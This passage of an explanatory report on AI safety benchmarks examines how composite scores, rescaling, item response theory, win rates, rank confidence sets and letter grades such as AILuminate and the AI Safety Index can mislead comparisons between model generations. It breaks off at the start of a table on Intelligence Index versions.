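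GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 0.144 on the composite. The two models differ by 0.58 on HarmBench. At a weight of 0.2, that difference contributes 0.116, or 81% of the gap. GPT-5's lead of 0.012 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes entirely from HarmBench, because the differences on the other four benchmarks cancel out.

The last column extends this calculation to all six models:

effective weight = weight × Cov(benchmark, composite) / Var(composite).

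Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two sets of scores rise and fall together, and Var is the variance. The effective weights add up to 100%. Each benchmark has a nominal weight of 20%, but HarmBench accounts for 82% of the variation in the composite and XSTest for 0.5%. Over-refusal, which only XSTest tests, therefore has almost no influence on how these models compare.

A reader who sees an average of five benchmarks will probably take it for a broad measure, but here it is close to a rescaled HarmBench score. One can defend this outcome on the grounds that benchmarks on which all models do well add little to a comparison, so the one that still separates models should decide it. But it also gives developers more incentive to improve on HarmBench than on the other four benchmarks. If Grok-4's successor matched GPT-5 on HarmBench, its composite would rise by 0.116, while perfect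 scores on the other four would add only 0.042 in total.

Effective weights depend on the group of models as well as on the benchmark. If a seventh model that refused half of all harmless prompts were added to the six, XSTest's effective weight would rise, even though the formula and the other models' scores had not changed.

### How rescaling changes the comparison

A tester who wants the benchmarks to count more equally can stretch each one to the same range with min-max scaling, which gives the worst model in the group 0 and the best 1. One point on a benchmark then counts in proportion to

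weight / (highest score − lowest score).

Among the six models, HarmBench scores span 0.58 and XSTest scores span 0.04, so after scaling, a point on XSTest counts 14.5 times as much as a point on HarmBench. Scaling keeps the six models in the same order but changes the gaps between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Llama 4 Maverick by 0.008 on the plain mean and by 0.25 after scaling, because scaling gives heavy weight to its small leads on three benchmarks with narrow score ranges.

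Min-max scaling also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the group, so a model can appear much less safe in a new edition of a ranking without having changed. With all six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a scaled composite of 0.71. Removing Grok-4 lowers it to 0.57. Grok-4 had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, at 0.92. Without Grok-4, Gemini's 0.97 is the lowest, so Gemini's scaled score on that benchmark falls from 0.63 to 0. Its scaled HarmBench score also falls, because the lowest score on that benchmark rises from 0.40 to 0.47.

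The same scaling alters the worked example. Suppose the tester takes the range for each of its five benchmarks from the closest HELM Safety benchmark in the table:

| Benchmark | Change, raw | Range in the group | Change, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | +0.04 | 0.58 | +0.07 |
| Basic safety | +0.01 | 0.08 | +0.13 |
| Red-team dialogues | +0.01 | 0.04 | +0.25 |
| Over-refusal | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
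| Bias questions | +0.01 | 0.06 | +0.17 |
| Composite | +0.012 | | +0.072 |

Harmful requests accounted for two thirds of New's raw gain but only 19% of its scaled gain. After scaling, the slight rise in over-refusal lowers New's score by more than three times as much as the improvement on harmful requests raises it. If the group's over-refusal scores had spanned less than 1.6 points, New would have scored below Old.

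Scaling also increases the margin of error, because dividing by a narrow range magnifies the noise on benchmarks where models hardly differ. With paired items and a correlation of 0.5, the raw gain of 0.012 had a margin of error of 0.010. The scaled gain of 0.072 has a margin of 0.132, even if the ends of each range are treated as exact. The gain is therefore statistically significant on the raw scale but well within the margin of error on the scaled one.

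A score measured against fixed reference points doesn't depend on how other models perform. Two capability benchmarks use such points. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) has agents run an online clothes shop. Its profit scale runs from zero, the result of a script that never acts, up to the result of the best script the researchers tried. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has agents take psychology experiments in a web browser and measures how far their accuracy is from the human average, in human standard deviations. Fixed points can also hide progress. *StoreBench* caps the profit score at the best script's result, so a successor that earned more than its predecessor would score no higher if both had already beaten that script.

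A tester could also replace pass rates with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretch the scale near 0 and 1 and so change which gain looks large. New's move from 0.80 to 0.84 on harmful requests adds 0.27 in log-odds, while its move from 0.98 to 0.99 on the basic prompts adds 0.70. The one extra pass among 100 basic prompts then supplies half of the composite's gain, and the 16 extra passes on harmful requests supply a fifth. One reason to prefer log-odds is that a fall in failures from 2% to 1% halves the harm and a fall from 20% to 16% does not, but the halving here rests on a single item.

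### Counting the same trait twice

A composite that includes two benchmarks of nearly the same trait gives that trait double weight. Suppose a composite averages three components with equal spread, and two of them are almost perfectly correlated while the third is unrelated to either. The correlated pair accounts for about 80% of the composite's variance. If the tester had included only one of the pair, that one would have accounted for 50%.

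Pal's jailbreak composite contains such a pair, attack success and the rise under jailbreaks. They have a correlation of 0.996, partly because the rise is the success rate with jailbreaks minus the success rate on plain requests, and the plain rates were mostly low. A successor that resists ten more jailbreaks in every hundred therefore improves on both of these components, out of four in total.

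The subtraction can also make a more harmful model score as safer, because the composite has no separate component for plain requests. DeepSeek-V3 complied with 1.8% of plain requests and 12.0% of the same requests inside jailbreaks, a rise of 10.2 points. If a successor complied with 4.8% of plain requests and was otherwise identical, its rise would be only 7.2 points, the lowest in the group, and its composite would be 0.93, up from DeepSeek-V3's 0.91.

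Testers can limit double counting by averaging related benchmarks into one subscore before combining it with the other scores. But highly correlated benchmarks may measure separate harms, and a tester may want each to carry its own weight. For example, refusal rates for weapons requests and for requests for child abuse material may correlate across models only because careful developers train for both.

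### Weights that come from the responses

Within a benchmark, a plain pass rate gives every item the same weight. Item response theory estimates the weights from the responses instead. The two-parameter formula is the one that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels, with the floor set to 0 and the ceiling to 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

P is again the chance of passing, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how well the item separates models of different ability. On a safety benchmark, "ability" means only the tendency to give responses that the benchmark counts as safe.

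Take two models with abilities of 0 and 0.5. On an item with b = 0 and a = 1, they pass with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.62. If a is 3, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.82, so the item separates them much better. On a very easy item, with b = −4 and a = 1, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.99, and the item says almost nothing about which model is abler. The Fisher information of an item measures how much it helps to pin down a model's ability:

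I = a² × P × (1 − P).

It is largest when the model has an even chance of passing.

Once the item parameters are known, a model's estimated ability depends only on the sum of a × x over the items, where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Passing an item with a = 3 therefore counts three times as much as passing one with a = 1. These weights reflect how well an item separates the models in the group, not how serious the harm is. If every model refuses a request for a nerve agent recipe, that item has no effect on the estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting their statistical models.

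Ability estimates can also make the safest models look further apart than their pass rates do. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to six safety benchmarks. On AnthropicRedTeam, 67 of 77 models had pass rates above 0.95, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this separation is real, since a model with a pass rate of 0.957 on 1,000 items fails 43 of them, while a model with a rate of 0.999 fails one.

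Differences at the very top are much less certain. Suppose all 1,000 items were equally difficult and had a = 1. A model with two failures and a model with one would differ by 0.7 in ability, and the standard error of that difference would be about 1.2. The ability scale widens the gap between these two models, but the only evidence for that gap is one extra failure.

### Three traits in eight benchmarks

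A composite score makes most sense as a measure of one thing if its parts rise and fall together. To find out whether safety benchmarks do, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave 5,255 items from eight benchmarks to 192 chat models with about one billion to about a trillion parameters. They collected one response per item at temperature 0 and scored it with the judge each benchmark's makers prescribe.

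They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model one ability per benchmark. For the 134 models with a valid score on every item, they then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could produce the correlations among the eight abilities. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

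They named the three traits after the benchmarks that belong to each:

- Refusal strictness covers three benchmarks of harmful requests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and an over-refusal benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, that runs in the opposite direction.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

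Ability on HarmBench correlates with ability on SORRY-Bench at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.77 and −0.67. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. An equal-weight average of the three benchmarks gives strict refusal twice the weight of willingness to answer. If a successor refused five more requests in every hundred on each benchmark, its score would rise by 0.05 on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and fall by 0.05 on OR-Bench-Hard, raising its average by 0.017. Its developer could advertise this as a safety improvement, although the model had only become more reluctant to answer.

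The negative correlation describes differences among models from many developers, so it does not prove that a developer has to accept more over-refusal to refuse more harmful requests in the next generation. But it does mean that testers should check both scores before treating a rise in refusals as progress.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested how well 25 adaptively chosen items could reproduce a composite's full ranking of models. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the ranking from those items correlated at 0.79 with the full ranking. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests counted in a model's favour, the correlation rose to 0.96. They conclude that a composite should combine compatible parts that point the same way.

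That conclusion holds for measuring refusal strictness, but the reversed composite would be a perverse safety score because needless refusals would raise it. The unreversed average combines two aims that work against each other, much as a car buyer weighs speed against fuel consumption. This average can be useful for a decision even though it measures no single trait, but choosing its weights means judging how many needless refusals are worth accepting to avoid one harmful answer.

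Some of the statistical criteria favoured three traits and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the safe conclusion. The traits' names only summarise which benchmark scores correlate, and nobody has yet checked them against other evidence. The third trait is the most doubtful, because the correlation between AdvBench and Health-ORSC may come partly from their shared scoring method. They are the only two of the eight benchmarks that the team scored by string matching, which means searching a response for set phrases. The sample of 134 models is also small compared with similar analyses of human tests, which often use thousands of people.

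### Several traits inside HarmBench

HarmBench accounts for most of the variation in HELM Safety's composite, but it probably measures more than one thing. Stewart and colleagues found that separate traits for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and copyright requests predicted the held-out results of 81 models better than a single trait did, in all five of their random splits of the data.

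Most of the separation comes from copyright. The traits for direct requests and longer scenarios correlate at 0.79, but they correlate with the copyright trait at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it recognises a request as harmful.

With the copyright items removed, two traits still predicted better than one, but only slightly (a prediction error of 0.278 against 0.293). The single-trait model in that comparison used the two-parameter formula, which had predicted worse on the full set than a simpler formula with equal discrimination for all items. The evidence that direct requests and longer scenarios measure different things is therefore weaker than the evidence about copyright.

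HELM Safety's 400 HarmBench items include 100 copyright requests. If a model refused none of them and its successor refused them all, those requests alone would raise the HarmBench score by 0.25 and the composite by 0.05, which is four times New's gain in the worked example.

Stewart and colleagues also checked for differential item functioning, which occurs when models with the same estimated ability but from different groups have different chances of passing an item. They matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal ability and looked for items on which the two groups still differed. If one trait explained all the results, they should have found hardly any such items. Their main test flagged 13, and a second test flagged 17.

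They then matched the models on a narrower ability, such as performance on copyright requests alone when testing copyright items. The number of flagged items fell from 13 to one on the main test and from 17 to two on the second. This fits the idea that the single score mixed several traits. Two models could have reached the same total in different ways, for instance one by refusing copyright requests and the other by refusing malware requests.

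The narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between the developers. Stewart and colleagues estimated each narrow ability from the same items they were testing, so a developer's particular strength on copyright requests would raise its ability estimate and disappear from the comparison. They acknowledge this and do not claim that the developers' models behave alike.

The study's groups are also small, and models from one developer share training methods, so they are not independent cases. The results depend on the strict pass rule and on HELM Safety's version of HarmBench, so a more lenient cut-off or HarmBench's original judge and attack methods could give a different structure.

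### Short tests that recover a ranking

Since many items carry little information, a tester can often reproduce a benchmark's ranking with a small subset of its items. In an adaptive test, the computer gives the model one item, updates the ability estimate, and chooses the item with the most Fisher information at that estimate. The items get harder when the model passes and easier when it fails. The tester can also choose one short list of informative items and use it for every model.

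Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated both methods on some of their models and tested them on ten held-out ones, repeating this over 70 to 100 random splits. They measured success by Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items it took to reach a correlation of about 0.9 with the full benchmark's ranking, and the correlation achieved with the same number of randomly chosen items.

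| Benchmark | All items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones. On a sixth benchmark, SafetyBench, the adaptive test had not reached 0.9 after 3,000 items, while random selection reached it after about 556. Adaptive testing therefore saves a lot of work, but only on some benchmarks.

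Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report similar reductions in test length. About ten adaptive items reproduced the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Three fixed 25-item tests, one for each trait, reproduced them with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94.

A correlation of 0.9 sounds high enough to compare Old with New, but it is not. With ten models, Spearman's correlation is

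1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 990.

Suppose a short test of ten models swaps first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down to ninth and tenth. Every model is then one place off and all five pairs are in the wrong order, but the correlation is 1 − 60/990 = 0.94, which still passes the threshold of 0.9. Successive generations from one developer are often neighbours in such a ranking. If the test swapped only Old and New, the correlation would be 0.99.

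High correlations are easy to reach when models differ widely, because even a crude test will usually rank a model scoring 0.98 above one scoring 0.40. The six models in the earlier table span that range on HarmBench. Whether a test can detect a small change depends on the error in its scores. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the 25-item test for refusal strictness had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. If the errors for two models are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.066 and a margin of error of about 0.13. New's gain of 0.04 on harmful requests would be well within that margin.

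The errors for two generations of one product line are probably correlated, which would narrow that margin, but a gain of 0.04 would exceed it only if the correlation were above 0.9. An adaptive test also gives the two models different items once their answers diverge, so the tester can no longer compare them item by item. A fixed short test avoids this. Both kinds of test may become less informative over time, because the item parameters were estimated from older models, and a new generation may pass nearly all the items that separated them.

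Short tests are still useful during development. A team can use 25 items a day to check whether a training run has badly damaged a model's refusals, and save the full benchmark for the comparison it plans to publish.

### Recomputing the result under other weights

A sensitivity analysis shows how far a conclusion depends on the weights. The tester recomputes the composite under many weightings and reports the share in which New leads. If all weightings that add up to 1 are equally likely and only one benchmark got worse, there is an exact formula for the share in which Old leads:

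L / (L + g₁) × L / (L + g₂) × … × L / (L + gₖ),

where L is the loss on that benchmark and the g's are the gains on the others. In the worked example L is 0.01, one gain is 0.04 and three are 0.01:

0.01/0.05 × 0.01/0.02 × 0.01/0.02 × 0.01/0.02 = 1/40.

New is ahead under 97.5% of weightings. By the same formula, GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the HELM Safety figures under about 89% of weightings. The 89% is approximate because the published scores have only two decimals. The gap between composites is 0.012 in both comparisons, but GPT-5 leads under a smaller share of weightings because Claude's advantage on BBQ is larger relative to GPT-5's gains elsewhere.

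The 97.5% depends on taking the pass rates as exact and all weightings as equally plausible, including those that put nearly all the weight on one benchmark, so it is not the probability that New is safer. A tester can instead limit the weights to a range that most people would accept. If each benchmark must have between 10% and 30% of the weight, New leads under every permitted weighting, by 0.007 to 0.017.

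Showing each gain next to its margin of error is more informative. The margins below assume paired items with a correlation of 0.5 on every benchmark.

| Weighting | New's gain | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | +0.012 | 0.010 |
| In proportion to the number of items | +0.011 | 0.008 |
| Half on harmful requests, the rest equal | +0.023 | 0.019 |
| No harmful requests, the rest equal | +0.005 | 0.009 |
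| Half on over-refusal, the rest equal | +0.004 | 0.011 |
| 70% on over-refusal, the rest equal | −0.002 | 0.014 |

New scores higher under five of these six weightings, but its gain exceeds the margin of error under only three. The choice of weights therefore affects whether the gain is statistically significant more than it affects which model scores higher. Someone who cares mainly about harmful requests has some evidence that New is better, while someone who cares mainly about over-refusal has no good evidence either way.

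Defenders of composites can reply that, in practice, changing the weights often leaves the order of models unchanged. StoreBench gives weights of 0.7 to profit, 0.2 to reliable service and 0.1 to staying on the job. Raghuvanshi and colleagues recomputed the scores of seven models, first with double the weight on reliability and then with profit alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places both times. CogArena combines scores for finishing an experiment, for accuracy and for reproducing known patterns of human behaviour. Fernandez and colleagues tried four weightings, and their four models ranked in the same order under each one when scores were averaged over all sessions.

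StoreBench's ranking was so stable because the models came in nearly the same order on profit and reliability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was first on both, Claude Opus 4.8 was second, the third and fourth models also held the same places on both, and Muse Spark 1.2 was last. All seven had full marks for staying on the job, so that component did not affect their order despite its 10% weight. A model that does at least as well as another on every component will never fall behind it, whatever the weights. The only trade-off was between Gemini 3.8 Flash, which earned more, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was more reliable, and they changed places when reliability counted for more.

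Safety composites probably contain more trade-offs than StoreBench does, because models that refuse more harmful requests tend to answer fewer harmless ones. Readers can check for trade-offs between any two generations by comparing their component scores. If the newer model is at least as good on every component, the choice of weights cannot reverse the result, and only measurement error remains in question. If it is worse on one, as New is on over-refusal, the developer should report how much weight that component can have before the order changes.

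In CogArena, the treatment of missing data mattered more than the weights. Qwen3-VL-235B came last with a composite of 26.4 over all sessions, but it did not finish many of the experiments. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged only the sessions with enough data to judge behaviour, its score rose to 48.3 and it moved up to third. The ranking was also less stable under this method, since counting only the human-like patterns moved the model up again, to second. Anyone who tests agents for safety also has to decide how to score unfinished tasks, and should use the same rule for both generations.

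## Ranks, win rates and letter grades

Many readers see safety scores only as ranks or letter grades. These are easier to understand than a score with a margin of error, but they leave out information needed to compare model generations.

### What a rank leaves out

A ranking shows the order of the scores but not the distances between them. Suppose a tester lists New (0.944) and Old (0.932) alongside three invented competitors, X (0.968), Y (0.939) and Z (0.905). New comes second and Old fourth. X leads New by 0.024 and New leads Y by 0.005, but each lead counts as one place in the ranking.

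Ranks also omit the standard errors. If two models' true composite scores differ by 0.005, and each is measured with a standard error of 0.0055 and independent errors, the measured difference has a standard error of √2 × 0.0055 = 0.0078. The true gap is only 0.64 times that, so the models appear in the wrong order about 26% of the time. If they share test items and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the order is still wrong about 18% of the time.

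Luck also tends to inflate the top-ranked model's score. If five equally safe models each had a standard error of 0.0055, the top one would score about 0.006 above its true value on average, because the model with the largest upward error would rank first.

A rank has no fixed reference point. If Old came third at its launch and five better models came out over the next year, Old would drop to eighth without changing. New could then enter sixth, three places below Old's original rank, despite scoring higher than Old.

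A rank can also rise while the score behind it falls. This happened in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies rather than models. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Alibaba Cloud's score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, but the company moved up from eighth place to sixth because xAI and DeepSeek fell further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. In the winter edition, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of one another, so a small gain could move a company several places.

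### Win rates

Some leaderboards combine benchmarks by counting wins. A model's mean win rate is the share of other models that it beats, averaged over the benchmarks:

W = (total wins over all benchmarks) / (k × (m − 1)),

where k is the number of benchmarks and m the number of models. If Old and New are the only models, New wins on four of the five benchmarks and has a mean win rate of 0.80, against 0.20 for Old. New's one extra pass on the basic prompts counts as a full win, and so do its 16 extra passes on harmful requests.

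Because each win is a win over another model, the result depends on which models are in the table. Here are three invented models, A, B and C, and a fourth, D, that arrives later:

| Benchmark | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Basic safety | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Red-team dialogues | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Over-refusal | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
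| Bias questions | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Plain mean | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| Mean win rate without D | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 | – |
| Mean win rate with D | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Without D, A beats B on three benchmarks and C on all five, which gives it 8 wins out of 10, while B has 7. D scores below both A and B on the first three benchmarks and between them on the last two, so adding it gives A three more wins and B five. B then leads A by 12 wins to 11 out of 15. If A is B's successor, adding a competitor with a lower average than either makes an apparent improvement look like a decline, even though the plain means of A and B stay the same.

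*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) connects this problem to voting theory by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. It calls a benchmark cardinal if it combines numerical scores and ordinal if it combines the rankings from each task. Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to ordinal benchmarks. With three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, keep the order of two candidates independent of the others, and avoid letting a single voter decide everything. Mean win rates fail the independence condition, so the order of two models can depend on which other models are included.

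Zhang and Hardt measured how much the order of the models differs between tasks (diversity) and how much irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model, affect the overall ranking (sensitivity). *BenchBench*, the project page for this work, reports results for seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. The more diverse a benchmark was, the more sensitive it was. Irrelevant changes can affect cardinal benchmarks too, since rescaling one task can change the order of the models' average scores.

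Diversity matters for win rates because a new model can reverse the order of two others only if each of them beats the other on some benchmarks. If A had beaten B on all five benchmarks in the example above, then on each one A would also have beaten every model that B beat, and no new model could have put B ahead. Such split results are likely in safety composites, given the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

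A developer should therefore compare Old's and New's win rates within the same edition of the table, not Old's at its launch with New's a year later. Even then, the difference between the win rates depends on which other models are in the table.

### Confidence sets for ranks

A tester can give a rank its own margin of error. *csranks* (2024), a software package, implements a method by Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm that works from differences between scores:

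1. For each pair of models, compute a confidence interval for the difference, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true differences 95% of the time.
2. For each model, count the others that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse, meaning that the interval excludes zero.
3. The best rank the model could have is 1 plus the number of clearly better models. The worst is the total number of models minus the number of clearly worse ones.

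The five models from the start of this section form ten pairs. The Bonferroni correction, a simple adjustment for multiple comparisons, raises the usual factor of 1.96 to 2.81 for ten pairs. If each composite score has an independent standard error of 0.0055, two models' scores must differ by 0.022 to count as clearly different.

| Model | Composite | Rank | Possible ranks (95%) | Expected rank |
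|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.968 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| New | 0.944 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 2.3 |
| Y | 0.939 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2.9 |
| Old | 0.932 | 4 | 2 to 4 | 3.8 |
| Z | 0.905 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

X is clearly first and Z clearly last, but the test cannot establish the order of the three models in between. The method's guarantee strictly holds only for large samples, as *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes, so the sets may be too narrow for small or saturated benchmarks.

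The tester could report this result as tied groups, with X first, New, Y and Old joint second, and Z fifth. Tied groups stop readers from treating a difference of 0.005 as a lead. But models don't always fall into separate groups. Suppose three models score 0.950, 0.940 and 0.930, and the smallest clear difference is 0.017. The first is clearly better than the third, but neither is clearly different from the second. The tester can avoid choosing a group for the second model by printing a range of ranks for each model (1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3).

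The last column of the table gives each model's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each of the other models is truly better. For New this is about 1 + 1.00 + 0.26 + 0.06 + 0.00 = 2.3, if the tester starts with no other information about the models. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* used expected ranks for 13 fertility clinics. The clinic in seventh place had a pregnancy rate of 27.7% and the one in ninth had 23.5%, but their expected ranks were 8.1 and 8.7. Uncertainty moves expected ranks towards the middle, though a reader may find a rank of 8.1 harder to understand than a tie.

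New and Old are tied in this table, although New's gain of 0.012 exceeded the margin of 0.010 when the two were compared directly on shared items with a correlation of 0.5. The ranking is less precise because it treats the errors as independent, and it also has to allow for ten comparisons instead of one. A developer who only wants to know whether New beats Old should therefore test that difference directly.

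### What happened with schools and hospitals

Governments published league tables of schools and hospitals long before anyone ranked language models. In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) compared schools in one English education authority by their results in A levels, the exams taken at about age 18. One school was clearly different from the six highest-scoring schools and another from the highest four, but no other pair could be told apart. In a larger data set, adjusted for pupils' earlier exam results, about two thirds of the comparisons between institutions were inconclusive.

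When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter compared each school's change from 1993 to 1994, no school's change was clearly different from any other's. Each measured change includes the error from both years, and the schools' true changes may have been small. Similarly, a table ranking developers by improvement between generations would be less reliable than a table of current scores, unless the developers' models had changed by very different amounts.

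In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998) found significant differences between the live birth rates of 52 British clinics, but great uncertainty about the clinics' ranks. Both can be true because a test can separate the best clinics from the worst without being able to rank those in the middle.

AI testers can give every model the same items, so they don't need to adjust for different pupils as school inspectors do. They can also narrow the uncertainty interval around a model's score by writing more items, whereas a small school can't enrol more pupils to narrow its own. Ranks of models can therefore be more reliable than ranks of schools, but only if testers use these advantages and publish the resulting uncertainty. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that rankings could help to identify extreme cases for closer study but should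 not serve as final judgements on individual institutions.

### Grades set against reference systems

Letter grades divide a scale at cut-off points, so they hide changes within a band and magnify changes that cross a cut-off. Suppose a tester gives an A to composites of 0.94 and above and a B to those from 0.90 up to 0.94. New gets an A and Old gets a B, which makes a gain of 0.012 look like a large improvement. If New's true composite is 0.944, with a standard error of 0.0049, New would get a B in about 21% of tests with fresh items. Unlike grade boundaries, the boundaries of a tied group depend on which models the test can separate.

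Cut-offs can also move. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry association. It puts single prompts from 12 categories of hazard to a chatbot and calculates the percentage of responses that break its rules. Most of its five grades depend on that percentage divided by the percentage for a reference system:

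| Grade | Rule | Violations allowed if the reference has 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violations | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | At most 2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | Between 2% and 6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times the reference | From 6% to under 12% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | At least 12% |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference, so that at least two such models get a grade of Good or better. If the reference is a 4% violation rate, a developer could cut violations from 5.9% to 2.1% and keep the same grade, but a further cut to 2.0% would raise it.

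Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which will raise the standard. This keeps the grades demanding but makes them unsuitable for comparing model generations. Suppose Old has 2.0% violations when the reference has 4.0%, and New has 1.6% when the reference has fallen to 3.0%. Old's ratio is 0.50, which earns a Very Good. New's ratio is 0.53, which earns only a Good, although its violation rate is lower. To compare the two, a reader needs either the violation percentages or grades recalculated against the same reference.

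The ratio is also noisy when violations are rare. If a model has 20 violations in 1,000 prompts and the reference has 40, the ratio is 0.50, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.85, assuming independent errors, and covers both Very Good and Good. Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the automatic judge an even greater source of uncertainty, and warn that a result's error band can span several grades. They designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, even though this produces many false alarms.

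They argue that bias has much less effect on grades because the reference score has the same bias. This protection is only partial because grades depend on the ratio of the two scores, and dividing them does not remove a shared error that subtracting them would. With the judge from the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 3% of harmless responses, a model with a true violation rate of 1% would score 3.9%, and a reference with a true rate of 4% would score 6.5%. The ratio would rise from its true value of 0.25 to 0.60, and the model would get a Good instead of a Very Good.

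### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

The AI Safety Index has fixed cut-offs, but the graders can change. A panel of experts grades each company in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute averages the panel's grades within each domain, then across domains. Four of the 37 indicators concern benchmark results, including HELM Safety, and most of the rest concern what the company does or discloses. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

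The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave OpenAI a C in summer 2025, a C+ in winter 2025 and a C in summer 2026. Its scores were 2.10, 2.31 and 2.28, and the boundary between the two grades is 2.30. OpenAI therefore returned to its original grade despite keeping six sevenths of its gain in score. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much between the last two editions, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

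Even the drop of 0.03 may not reflect any change at OpenAI. Six of the Future of Life Institute's eight winter reviewers returned for the summer edition, and one new reviewer joined them. If one of the seven summer reviewers graded every domain a third of a letter more strictly than a predecessor, every company's score would fall by about 0.04. The reviewers also apply no fixed weights to the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a standard error.

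The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use. Both belong to the current harms domain, where OpenAI's grade rose from C− to C, so they do not obviously account for its lower total. OpenAI's grades fell in risk assessment (from B to C+), governance (from C+ to C) and information sharing (from B to B−). It took the lead in risk assessment even though its grade there fell. These domain grades are a better starting point for working out what changed than the loss of the plus sign.

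### When a rank is the right report

A buyer choosing among the models on sale today needs to know which is best now. The missing reference point does little harm here, because the buyer hardly needs to know how the models would have ranked a year ago. *csranks* can also calculate a shortlist of the models that might be among the best few. In the five-model example, the shortlist for first place contains only X. If X is too expensive, the buyer can choose among New, Y and Old on price or on a component that matters for the product, such as over-refusal.

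Ranks can also be more reliable than scores when an error affects all models alike. A strict judge lowers every pass rate but may leave the order unchanged. The two judges of the Bengali benchmark, for example, differed in strictness but ranked the models in roughly the same order. On a single benchmark, the order is also the same whether the tester reports pass rates or log-odds. A tester who trusts the order but not the size of the gaps can reasonably publish ranks if the table gives their uncertainty, the date and the full list of models tested.

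A model can rank first without being safe enough, since the best of five poor models also comes first. A buyer with a firm requirement, such as at most 1% failures on prompts about self-harm, should apply it to the scores and rank only the models that meet it.

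## Changes in the test and in how models behave when tested

A margin of error is valid only if Old and New take the same test and behave in it as they would elsewhere. If either condition fails, the comparison contains a systematic error. Adding test items narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the systematic error.

### When the test changes

Artificial Analysis publishes a version history for its capability composite, the Intelligence Index. It released four new versions in September 2026 alone. Here are the scores of four models on v4.1, from June, and on v4.2 and v4.3, both from September:

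| Model | v4.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
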